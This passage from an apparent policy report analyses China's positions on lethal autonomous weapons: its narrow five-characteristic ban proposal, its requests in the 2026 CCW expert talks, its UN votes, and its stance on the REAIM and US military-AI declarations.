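The scheme also defines acceptable weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with humanitarian law. Many imaginable weapons would fail this test without having all five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. For example, a missile launcher that nobody can stop but that never learns would fall into neither category.

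China proposed to prohibit only the weapons it classed as unacceptable. For acceptable weapons, it wanted each country to choose its own measures "based on their own national situation", and it proposed nothing for the weapons in between. A generous reader could conclude that China wants no state to use any weapon that people cannot suspend. That would be a serious restriction, but China did not propose a ban on all such weapons.

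### The definition applied to real and imagined weapons

The table shows which of the five characteristics each of six weapons has. One of the six is a hypothetical weapon invented to have all five. The answers assume that the task begins after someone switches the weapon on and that no one intervenes before the task ends.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human during the task | Cannot be stopped | Attacks regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Inside the ban |
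|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an abort command | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Drone swarm told to attack anything in an area, with no recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| Robot that hunts tanks and keeps learning, with an off switch | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Simple anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
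| Swarm with no recall that attacks anything and keeps learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. If it looks only for radars, does not learn, and its operator can call it off, it lacks three of the characteristics. Even if the operator could not call it off, it would fall outside the ban because it would still lack the other two.

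An air-defence gun in automatic mode fires at objects that approach like a missile or a shell. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts discussed such weapons in April 2018 and heard a presentation on an existing system against rockets, artillery and mortars, according to its *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). The system needs a high level of automation to react fast enough, but an operator oversees it and can intervene. The crews of some guns of this type may have only seconds to do so, so the ICRC might doubt that anybody really controls them. Still, a ban that included these guns would leave ships and bases without a defence against missiles, and it is hard to fault China for leaving them out of the ban it has offered.

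The omission of swarms is more troubling. Suppose an army releases a hundred armed drones with orders to attack anything that moves inside a square on the map, and cannot recall them. The government could argue that the drones do not attack "regardless of conditions", since they attack only inside the square. Even if that argument failed, the drones would fall outside the ban because they do not learn. Drone swarms already exist. In March 2026 a Chinese state company showed one operator directing up to 96 drones, as Mako reported in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026).

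A simple landmine has four of the five characteristics, and falls outside the proposed ban only because it cannot learn. It kills, it needs no human involvement once soldiers have laid it, nobody can call it off, and it explodes under children and soldiers alike.

Unlike the mine, the tank-hunting robot can learn from experience. It might change how it identifies tanks after every encounter, until it begins to fire at tractors. Delegates in 2018 asked whether a weapon like this would need a new legal review each time an army used it. Under China's scheme, only the off switch keeps it out of the unacceptable group. Its owner might even call it acceptable, though it would be hard to show that its software is reliable if the software has changed since its last test.

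The ban would still cover the swarm that attacks anything, cannot be recalled and keeps learning. Its designers could take it out of the ban by fitting a radio receiver for a stop command, freezing the software before launch, having an officer approve the first target, or adding a rule that makes it spare some targets. The expert group discussed a design for an underwater vessel that compares sonar readings with a shipping register and does not fire torpedoes at civilian ships. Such a vessel would remain outside the ban, however independent it became, because it checks its targets.

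### Would the ban forbid anything new?

A weapon that kills regardless of its target cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks that don't distinguish between them. The fourth characteristic therefore makes it almost certain that any weapon covered by the ban is already illegal to use. A lawyer might still defend such a weapon case by case where there are no civilians, such as in a remote stretch of ocean, but China's protocol would rule out that defense. It would also give states a short rule to teach their forces, which has some value even when the conduct is already illegal.

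Armies have little reason to want these weapons. A machine that attacks regardless of target would attack the soldiers who released it, and they could not stop it. The fifth characteristic, learning in real time, is another reason not to want them. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that weapons with this ability almost certainly cannot go through the testing that armed forces need before they can permissibly field a weapon. Kania thought the PLA especially unlikely to release fully autonomous "killer robots", because its command culture prizes central control and it is reluctant to give even its own officers much independence. A desperate government might still want such a weapon, or engineers might build one by accident, but both are unlikely.

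*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, calls the 2018 criteria "technologically and logically implausible". The logical objection has some merit. The fourth and fifth characteristics are an odd combination, because a machine that attacks everything has no need to learn what to attack. But it could still learn to fly better or to hide, so a weapon could have both characteristics.

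### What a ban on use leaves free

The ban China described in 2018 would prohibit only the use of the weapons in war. A state that accepted it could still design, test, manufacture and stockpile them.

It is unclear whether China could also sell these weapons. The phrase "limited to use only" suggests that it could, but the protocol on blinding lasers, which China repeatedly cites as its model, forbids transfer as well as use. The 2022 working paper does not settle the question. It refers to prohibiting "such weapons systems" without limiting the prohibition to use, so it could be read as covering production too. But the same sentence recommends the laser protocol, which does not prohibit production, and nothing in the paper withdraws the delegation's 2018 answer.

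China has a reasonable case for banning only the use of these weapons. The software that lets a drone follow a tank is close to the software that lets one follow a lost hiker, so a ban on the first kind of research would interfere with the second. In its 2018 paper, China warned against any prejudged outcome "which may impede the development of AI technology". Armies also need to study dangerous weapons to defend against them. The laser protocol shows that a ban on use can succeed without a ban on production. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) itself cited that protocol as an example of a ban that came before the weapons.

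The main objection to banning only the use of these weapons is that every party can stay ready to break the ban. A government that has the weapons in storage needs only an order to use them, and its rivals, knowing this, will want their own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its production, and several states built up large stocks. A treaty against possessing chemical weapons, with inspectors to enforce it, came only in 1993. Blinding lasers are a less worrying precedent because few armies wanted them, but many armies want autonomous weapons.

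This objection has less force against the weapon China defined, since hardly anyone would want to stockpile it. The greater danger is that a permitted weapon could quickly become a banned one. Suppose a state owns the swarm from the last row of the table, but with a stop command fitted. That swarm is legal to build, own and use. A software update that disables the command would make it a banned weapon without changing how it looks from the outside.

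That also makes a ban on use hard to verify. After an attack, investigators might recover pieces of a drone and prove that it was lethal. To show that it had all five characteristics, they would also need to prove that no person intervened, that nobody could have stopped it, that it would have attacked any target, and that it had learned more than its makers expected. The evidence would be in the software, the operating records and the makers' files, nearly all of which the suspected state would hold. That state could claim that the weapon fell outside the ban because an officer was monitoring it on a screen.

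Verifying a ban on production would be difficult too. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how outsiders can check claims about AI, found it unclear what hardware checks on military AI would look like or whether they would work. It suggested that there might be a bottleneck in the manufacture of lethal autonomous weapons, and mentioned limits on range, payload or endurance, which inspectors could measure without reading any code. But these limits would apply equally to drones with a human pilot, and China has not asked for any such limits.

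### How the American and Red Cross definitions differ

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator supervises and can override it. The ICRC also defines autonomous weapons by their autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Neither definition requires the weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and note that it covers some missile interceptors and even landmines. It would also cover the loitering munition and the air-defence gun in the table.

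The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly but opposed a treaty against any of them. It uses its definition mainly to decide which weapons need particular care. Its rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains that this wording deliberately permits weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting. In the expert group, the United States at first preferred not to negotiate a definition, and its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed that states identify characteristics instead. China called for a treaty but defined the weapons so narrowly that the treaty would cover almost no weapons, so the two countries differed less in practice than the list of 26 states suggested.

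### Why is the definition so narrow?

Kania reads China's position as "strategic ambiguity", intended to keep its options open while sounding sympathetic to a ban. A treaty against weapons with all five characteristics could serve as a symbol, and would implicitly legitimise weapons that lacked any one of them. She suggested that Beijing might also be trying to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue. This would fit the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", the use of law to restrict an opponent and claim the moral advantage.

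Kania notes that on the day the delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force published details of a competition to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. This shows that China was continuing its research, as the delegation had openly said it would, but not that the diplomats meant to deceive anyone. Kania also found a much broader definition in a 2011 PLA dictionary, which includes any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. However, the dictionary was defining an "artificial intelligence weapon", which one would expect to be a wider category. Her argument is strongest where it depends on the text alone, because the five characteristics do leave China free to build almost anything. She was more careful about motives, and wrote only of what China "might" intend.

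China has been clear since 2022 that its proposed ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics. Its position remains ambiguous on what human control means and what would happen to weapons that belong to neither group. Mako writes that China insists on "meaningful human control", but China rejected that phrase as vague in its 2016 paper, and in its 2022 paper it asks only for "human control", without defining it.

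Chinese officials defended their narrow definition in the 2022 working paper. They argued that because the technology has civilian uses, broader talks would produce more disagreement and achieve less. They added that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern when it plays no part in killing, as in a reconnaissance drone. The point about disagreement is sensible in a forum that works by consensus. But Wareham's report shows that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel refused to negotiate any new law in 2018, so a narrow definition had not persuaded them.

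Some Chinese delegates deny that the definition is narrow. In interviews for a study quoted in the forum post on China's position, they said they expected technology to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries like the United States. They may well be right, but this defends only the second characteristic. A weapon with no human oversight would still fall outside China's ban if it chose its targets or did not learn.

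*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) traces China's position to competing practices in its economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. The narrow definition separates the weapons China condemns from the uses of AI it considers "beneficial". On this account, the definition could be a compromise between parts of the Chinese state rather than a single plan. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), which examines official, military and academic writing in China, comes closer to Kania's view. It finds that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security. It also finds that human control, in Chinese discussions, means above all control led by the Communist Party. The Party wants firm command of the army, which gives it its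 own reasons to oppose weapons that nobody can stop, so China may be sincere about the small class it has offered to ban.

Like China, Britain once defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified. Lundgren and Wood describe a 2017 British definition that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed Britain to announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It later softened the definition.

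### Verdict on the six questions

1. **Legal form.** A proposal to negotiate a treaty. It has no legal force of its own, and China has not promised to observe the ban in the meantime.
2. **Who is bound.** Nobody yet. A protocol would bind the states that accepted it, including China if it joined.
3. **The act.** Refraining from the use of weapons with all five characteristics. Research, production and stockpiling would stay legal, and the position on transfer is unclear.
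4. **Definitions.** More detailed than in the 2021 position paper. But China does not explain when a task begins, whose expectations a weapon must exceed, or what counts as human control.
5. **Detection.** Very unlikely without access to the weapon's software and the user's records.
6. **Consequence.** None today. Once a protocol was in force, an injured state could claim reparation.

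## How has China acted when the talks on autonomous weapons had to decide?

A government risks little by proposing a treaty until other states are ready to negotiate one. In 2026 they came close. The Group of Governmental Experts agreed in September on a text that could become the basis for a treaty, and in November the parties to the CCW had to decide whether to start negotiating. Both decisions needed consensus, and China let both pass. But it was not among the states leading the push for a treaty, and in the expert group it asked for changes that would have made the text less strict. On one point, the text would have been weaker than China's own 2022 proposal.

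### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly took a position on autonomous weapons before the CCW was ready to. On 1 November 2023, its First Committee approved an Austrian resolution on the urgent need to address these weapons. The United States voted in favour. China abstained, along with Israel, Iran and five others, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). Similar resolutions followed in the next two years.

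| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |

Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, announced the later committee totals in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). For the full Assembly, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the first two figures, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the third. These majorities don't show that China had changed its position, because a single state's vote appears only in country-by-country records, such as the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report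 of the First Committee* (2025).

China's abstention in 2023 is hard to reconcile with its stated wish for a treaty, because the resolution was not binding. Egypt, which voted in favour, said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. China says much the same about human control. But it also holds that the CCW is the right forum for the subject, and it has a veto there that it lacks in the Assembly. It may have been objecting to the forum rather than to new rules.

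The 2025 resolution sent the question back to the CCW, calling on the convention's parties to complete the text the expert group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiation".

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The expert group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding document, so governments could work on the wording while they disagreed about whether it should become law. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft called the rolling text and revised it after each round. The group had not finished its work by the evening of Friday 4 September 2026, so he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that keeps the official date unchanged while delegates continue. The group then adopted its report. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal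 autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, reported that the agreement was reached on Saturday and that 128 countries supported it.

The first element is a working definition. A draft from the previous winter, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Shortly before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained how to read the final version. By that reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people carrying out the attack choose the specific target or a specific group of targets, as when they fire a missile at a column of tanks that an officer has located. It falls inside if they choose only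 a category and the weapon picks the objects within it, as when they send a drone to find and attack tanks in a valley.

The text then bans some systems and regulates the rest. Nigeria summarised the June draft in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The draft prohibited systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that have effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, or that cannot otherwise comply with international humanitarian law. For other systems, it set out safeguards, including a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, timely deactivation, legal reviews and testing. The following week, the chair presented the adopted version to a preparatory meeting and confirmed that it still contained both prohibitions and regulations, in a speech included in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference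 of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

The adopted elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons is lawful. The June draft had "human judgment and control", and states argued at length over the word order. Israel thought people could read the June wording as a demand for continuous supervision. Pakistan objected that if only the judgment is called human, the control might be something a machine exercises over itself. Ukraine said both terms were still "not entirely defined", which it thought could be a deliberate strategy. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed the June paragraph on human control among the key elements to keep.

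On 3 September, the chair also dropped a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other matters, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept the treaty word "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reported complaints in January about another provision, which would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The ICRC (2026) wanted any future treaty to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Austria said afterwards that the outcome was well below its expectations, and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

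### What China asked to change

The UN produces its transcripts by speech recognition, partly from interpreters' speech. China's exact wording is therefore often uncertain, but the substance of its requests is clear enough.

On 31 August China accepted the general structure of the definition but asked for two changes. First, it wanted to delete a sentence under which a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person has programmed it with a set of potential targets or their characteristics. China called the sentence vague and worried that it would cover ordinary missiles. The worry is reasonable, and Brazil, which wanted a broader definition, also accepted that existing fire-and-forget missiles should be excluded. But another sentence already excluded weapons whose users pick the specific target. Pakistan called the sentence that China wanted to delete "the heart of the paragraph". Without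 it, the owner of a tank-hunting drone could argue that a human had chosen the targets by programming it to look for tanks.

Second, China wanted the text to specify that these weapons are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Russia, India, South Korea and the United States also wanted lethality in the main sentence of the definition, but the word "designed" would have narrowed the definition further. It would have excluded a loitering munition built to destroy radars, even if the warhead killed the crew every time. Switzerland warned that the word would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. That afternoon, according to the United Nations, Ireland called it another loophole, and Panama pointed out that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property.

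The chair immediately warned China that removing parts of the paragraph would "tear apart the text". He was also wary of the word "designed" because he disliked the results of its use in another CCW protocol. China could have replied that the protocol on blinding lasers, its preferred model for a treaty, also covers only weapons "specifically designed" for the forbidden purpose. China lost on both points. The sentence about programmed targets stayed in, and the chair recorded that the group had considered wording based on design but had not adopted it. He also said that capability governs "the manner of engagement", which suggests that the definition may mention lethal force in some form after all. That would be a partial success for China and the four states that had asked for it.

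The next day, 1 September, China first sided with the states that wanted stronger wording on human control. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that human control should be the core of the provision and that judgment is part of control. As a compromise, it backed the return to "human judgment and control" that Pakistan and the African states wanted. It also wanted to keep a sentence explaining that control need not be constant. The group adopted the other word order, which Britain and Israel had supported.

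China then turned to the practical measures, where it wanted less.

| What the draft measure covered | What China asked for |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with an assessment of legal duties | Delete the second half, because countries understand their legal obligations differently |
| Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation | Keep only the types of target |
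| No change to a weapon's mission parameters after activation unless a human makes or authorises it | Reword it, because it might imply constant control and rule out authorisation in advance |
| The ability to deactivate the weapon in time | Include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed" when developing the weapon |

The request on deactivation is the hardest to reconcile with China's record. In 2022 China wrote that people must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. In 2026 its delegation read out, in English, a sentence saying that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". That wording would allow a government to build a weapon with no off switch and say that none was needed.

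China gave the practical reason that some small drones switch themselves off when they lose contact, so a separate command would add little. Singapore raised a similar problem with air defence, where nobody has time to intervene, and Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which no one can abort the attack. These are good arguments for exceptions, but China's sentence would have made the ability to stop a weapon optional in every case.

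The limits on time and area matter because a commander's information goes out of date. Brazil gave the example of a munition that can loiter for hours or even days while the situation its user assessed at launch changes. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time and required only that the user be able to impose limits. China replied that the real test is whether an attack respects the law, and that armies can meet it in different ways. Israel likewise saw the measures as a list of tools rather than requirements, and said the United States and South Korea shared this view. China was therefore not alone in trying to loosen this part of the text, but most of the states on its side here do not want a treaty.

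### How the elements compare with China's own ban

The September definition is far wider than China's five characteristics of a weapon it would ban. It covers a radar-hunting drone that searches by itself, regardless of whether anyone can recall it, whether it can learn or whether it kills at random. China could still accept the September text because it supplies the general definition that China had left for later and, as France and Pakistan both stressed, describes the systems under discussion without forbidding any of them.

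The June draft and China's proposal differ mainly in what they prohibit. The June draft would ban a system for a single defect, while China's proposal would ban only systems that have all five characteristics at once. An inherently indiscriminate system, such as a swarm that attacks anything in an area, would be banned under the June draft even if people could stop it and it could not learn. China's proposal would not ban it. If the adopted version kept the June draft's form of prohibitions, China has joined a consensus on a wider ban than it has ever proposed.

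China gave up little by doing so. Humanitarian law already forbids the use of indiscriminate weapons, and Türkiye put on record that every "must" in the text reflects duties states already have. China tried to loosen the safeguards, which would have added more to those duties.

### What joining the consensus commits China to

Joining the consensus gave China no new legal duty. The chair told delegates during the final week that they were "not making a legally binding instrument". The report recommends that the Review Conference "consider and endorse" the elements without prejudice to later discussions. If China fielded a weapon that the elements would prohibit, it would break the law only if an existing rule already forbade that weapon. Türkiye stated that the text creates no obligations and does not prove that any rule is customary law. China made no such reservation when it welcomed the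 report at the preparatory meeting, but it had little need to, because the phrase "without prejudging its nature" already protects every party.

The consensus has some political weight. For years China's first demand was that states agree on a definition, and they now have a working one that China accepted. If China asks again in 2027 to limit the talks to systems designed to kill people, others can answer that the group already considered that idea and did not adopt it. But the definition allows later changes, including the exclusion of particular types of weapon, so China can reopen the question without contradicting what it accepted.

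### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had said in a message to the preparatory meeting that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC saw the conference as the clearest path available to treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

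Jurist, a legal news service, reported that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement on the proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Because the talks require consensus, either country could have blocked the proposal alone, even though Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

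The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will draft provisions and then recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted the Brazilian ambassador as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

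Neither account names China among the states that blocked the mandate or the seven that asked for it. The outcome is very close to what China had requested at the preparatory meeting in September, when it said it expected the conference to build on the expert group's report and reach "a mutually acceptable mandate for next step work" through negotiations based on consensus. Those negotiations were to be about the mandate. Unlike Austria at the same meeting, China did not ask for negotiations on a treaty, and it did not repeat Russia's claim that there is no convincing case for new restrictions.

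China supports a new protocol, but only "when the conditions are mature", as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in a text published in October 2025. It does not support starting negotiations now. On the first day of the September session, Brazil read out a statement for 39 parties that called the June draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The parties included Germany, as well as France, which had refused in 2018 to negotiate any new law. China did not join the statement, even though it had called for a ban that year.

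### Does China want a treaty?

China has supported a binding protocol in some form since 2016, accepts in principle that new law is needed, and did not use its veto in September or November. A sympathetic observer would say that China favours a protocol and that the United States and Russia are blocking it. Those two countries did resist a negotiating mandate, so this account is right about who objected openly.

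China supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it also defends the consensus rule that lets Russia block one. Its working paper of November 2025 listed adherence to consensus among the principles it wanted the convention to follow. A sceptic would say that China can safely favour a treaty while the rule holds, because others will block it, and that a government eager for a treaty would have reason to resent the rule. But the rule also protects China from a broader treaty than it wants, and many states that sincerely want a protocol also prefer to negotiate in the CCW because the main military powers belong to it.

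China's conduct in the expert group suggests something between the two. All its requests on the definition and the safeguards, except the one on the order of "judgment" and "control", would have left armies more freedom. This fits a government that would accept a narrow treaty but is in no hurry for a broad one. Mako's reading for the Lieber Institute, that conditions will be ripe once states agree on definitions and scope, is consistent with this pattern. If that reading is right, the September consensus has weakened China's reason for waiting.

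The end of the new mandate in 2028 will be a fair test. If the expert group has an agreed text by then and China calls for a binding protocol while Russia and the United States still object, the sympathetic account will gain some support, but not much, because China would know that the protocol was going to fail. If Russia and the United States dropped their objections and China then said that conditions were still not mature, the sceptics would be right.

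China's vote on a General Assembly resolution to open treaty negotiations would reveal more about its intentions, because China could not rely on another state to block the resolution. A vote in favour would have real consequences for China, since the talks would go ahead. A vote against or an abstention would reveal less, because China could say that it objected only to moving the talks out of the CCW. China could also show its sincerity without waiting for other states, by publishing a draft protocol or declaring that it will never use the weapons it has proposed to ban.

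### Verdict on the six questions

1. **Legal form.** The September elements are agreed wording in an expert report, with no legal force. The November mandate is a decision to keep working.
2. **Who is bound.** No state has to follow the elements. The mandate gives the expert group a task and does not oblige China to accept the result.
3. **The act.** China has agreed to two more years of talks. It has not agreed to give up any weapon or to support a binding treaty by a given date.
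4. **Definitions.** Much better than before, because states now share a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Control and judgment remain undefined.
5. **Detection.** Outsiders can follow what China says in the open sessions and compare it with its earlier papers, but much of the bargaining takes place in informal meetings. The talks provide no way to inspect weapons.
6. **Consequence.** If China blocked a treaty in 2028 it would break no rule, but it would find it harder to blame others for the lack of one.

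## Which declarations on responsible military AI has China endorsed, and which has it declined?

China has endorsed one of the four main declarations on responsible military AI, the REAIM Call to Action of February 2023. It never joined the Political Declaration that the United States launched the same month, and it declined the REAIM texts of 2024 and 2026. None of the four is legally binding. Governments can only endorse such declarations or stay out, whereas in the CCW China could negotiate a text and block it if negotiations failed.

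### What China endorsed in The Hague

China and the United States were among the more than 50 countries that endorsed the Call to Action, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister gave a higher figure in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), announcing that more than 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of the first summit.

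The REAIM (2023) Call to Action has 25 paragraphs, most of which state what the endorsers recognise, stress, welcome or encourage. Two come closer to a promise. In one, the endorsers declare that "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use AI in the military domain. In the other, they are "committed to continuing the global dialogue". The text only invites states to develop national frameworks and principles. The endorsers also recognise that a military that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind, which a government can cite to justify adopting it quickly.

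The Dutch government, as host, asked little of the countries that endorsed REAIM 2023. According to its *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), they agree that responsible use of AI deserves more political attention and that efforts to bring it about deserve support.

Even so, the Call to Action committed China to more than its 2021 position paper, which called on "countries" in general to treat humans as ultimately responsible. In The Hague, China endorsed a sentence that begins "we will". That sentence promises only an effort, and the text does not define oversight or specify which officials must answer for a mistake. China has kept the easier promise, to continue the dialogue, by sending delegations to both later summits.

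### The declaration China never joined

The United States announced its Political Declaration at the same summit, on 16 February 2023. The declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November, according to the commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. By mid-November 45 countries had joined, with China "notably absent", Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The total had reached 54 by March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin, 2024).

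The declaration sets out ten measures, each beginning "States should". They include training for operators, testing throughout a system's life, and senior officials' review of weapons and other high-consequence systems. In a separate list of commitments, the endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. The other three texts contain nothing as direct as these commitments.

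China had already recommended many of the measures in the American text. Its 2021 paper called for trained operators and for efforts to ensure that people could suspend a weapon at any time. The American text is weaker on suspension, because it mentions deactivation only as one example of a safeguard. Endorsing it would mainly have added a duty to carry out the measures within the PLA and to tell outsiders something about that work, although each government decides how much information is "appropriate".

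Joining would also have brought Chinese officials into a process that the United States ran. The State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsers in March 2024, and the United States was to chair the working groups with Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal.

### Seoul and the nuclear clause

China was represented at the Seoul summit in September 2024, along with 95 other governments, but did not endorse its Blueprint for Action. About 60 governments did, including the United States. Lee reported for Reuters, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, that the blueprint had more practical guidelines than the 2023 text.

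It does cover more practical subjects, but in weak language. In REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), states "encourage" effective legal reviews, in which government lawyers check whether a weapon is lawful. On testing, states commit only to "further discussions" and dialogue about measures such as rigorous protocols. China would have had to change very little to comply with either provision.

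The clause on nuclear weapons was new. It describes human control and involvement as "especially crucial" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. The word "informing" extends the principle beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader first. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) described the text as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control", which is too strong, because the clause could still let a state use AI to analyse radar data, provided that people stayed involved and in control.

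The Blueprint also urges strong controls to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors", a term it does not define. China had asked in 2021 for fewer barriers to technology, and may have seen this clause as encouragement for export controls. However, the clause adds that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI.

### A Coruña drops the clause

The Pathways to Action, which the third summit produced in February 2026, omits the nuclear clause. None of its 28 paragraphs mentions nuclear weapons. The Global Commission on REAIM, the summits' own expert body, had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS found the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That is probably part of the explanation, but the United States, also nuclear-armed, had accepted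 the clause in Seoul.

On other subjects, the 2026 text is the most detailed of the three from REAIM. In it, REAIM invites "all stakeholders, as applicable" to "conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, match each system to the uses for which they have tested it, and consider crisis communication arrangements. A state could endorse the text and still decline most of these invitations. Sharing information is also voluntary and subject to national security.

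| Subject | The Hague, 2023 (China endorsed) | US declaration, 2023 (did not join) | Seoul, 2024 (declined) | A Coruña, 2026 (declined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Work to keep humans responsible; importance of oversight | Responsible human chain of command; senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on judgement and control over force | AI that advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it |
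| Legal reviews | Nothing | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Encourage effective procedures | Conduct reviews, in line with existing duties and national procedures |
| Testing | Warning about adopting AI without enough of it | "Appropriate and rigorous", over the whole life cycle | Discuss protocols | Promote robust testing, with certification where appropriate |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nothing | Keep human control and involvement | Nothing |
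| Follow-up | More dialogue; exchange of good practice | Implement the measures, publish information, hold further talks | More dialogue | Voluntary exchange of policies and review methods; possible visits |

Support fell sharply at the A Coruña summit, where 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the text by the close. That number rose to 40 by late February. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsing countries, including three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) but not China or the United States.

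China also issued a statement at the summit. The Foreign Ministry's readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, mostly repeats what "all countries should" do, but in one sentence China says that it will develop its military use of AI, "refrain from engaging in an AI arms race" and be transparent about its policy. That is more direct than anything in the 2021 paper. It is still far from a binding unilateral declaration, because nobody has defined an AI arms race and the head of the delegation was a deputy director-general, too junior to have automatic authority to bind the state. China also left open what it means by transparency, and it declined a text asking for voluntary exchanges of information.

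### The same subject at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, have also sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI every year since 2024. The 2025 resolution set up a three-day meeting and encouraged states to address the technology's opportunities and risks. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), 166 states voted for it in the First Committee, five abstained, and Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China was not among the opponents and few states abstained, so it very probably voted in favour. Klare reports that the United States supported the 2024 resolution, but does not give China's vote that year.

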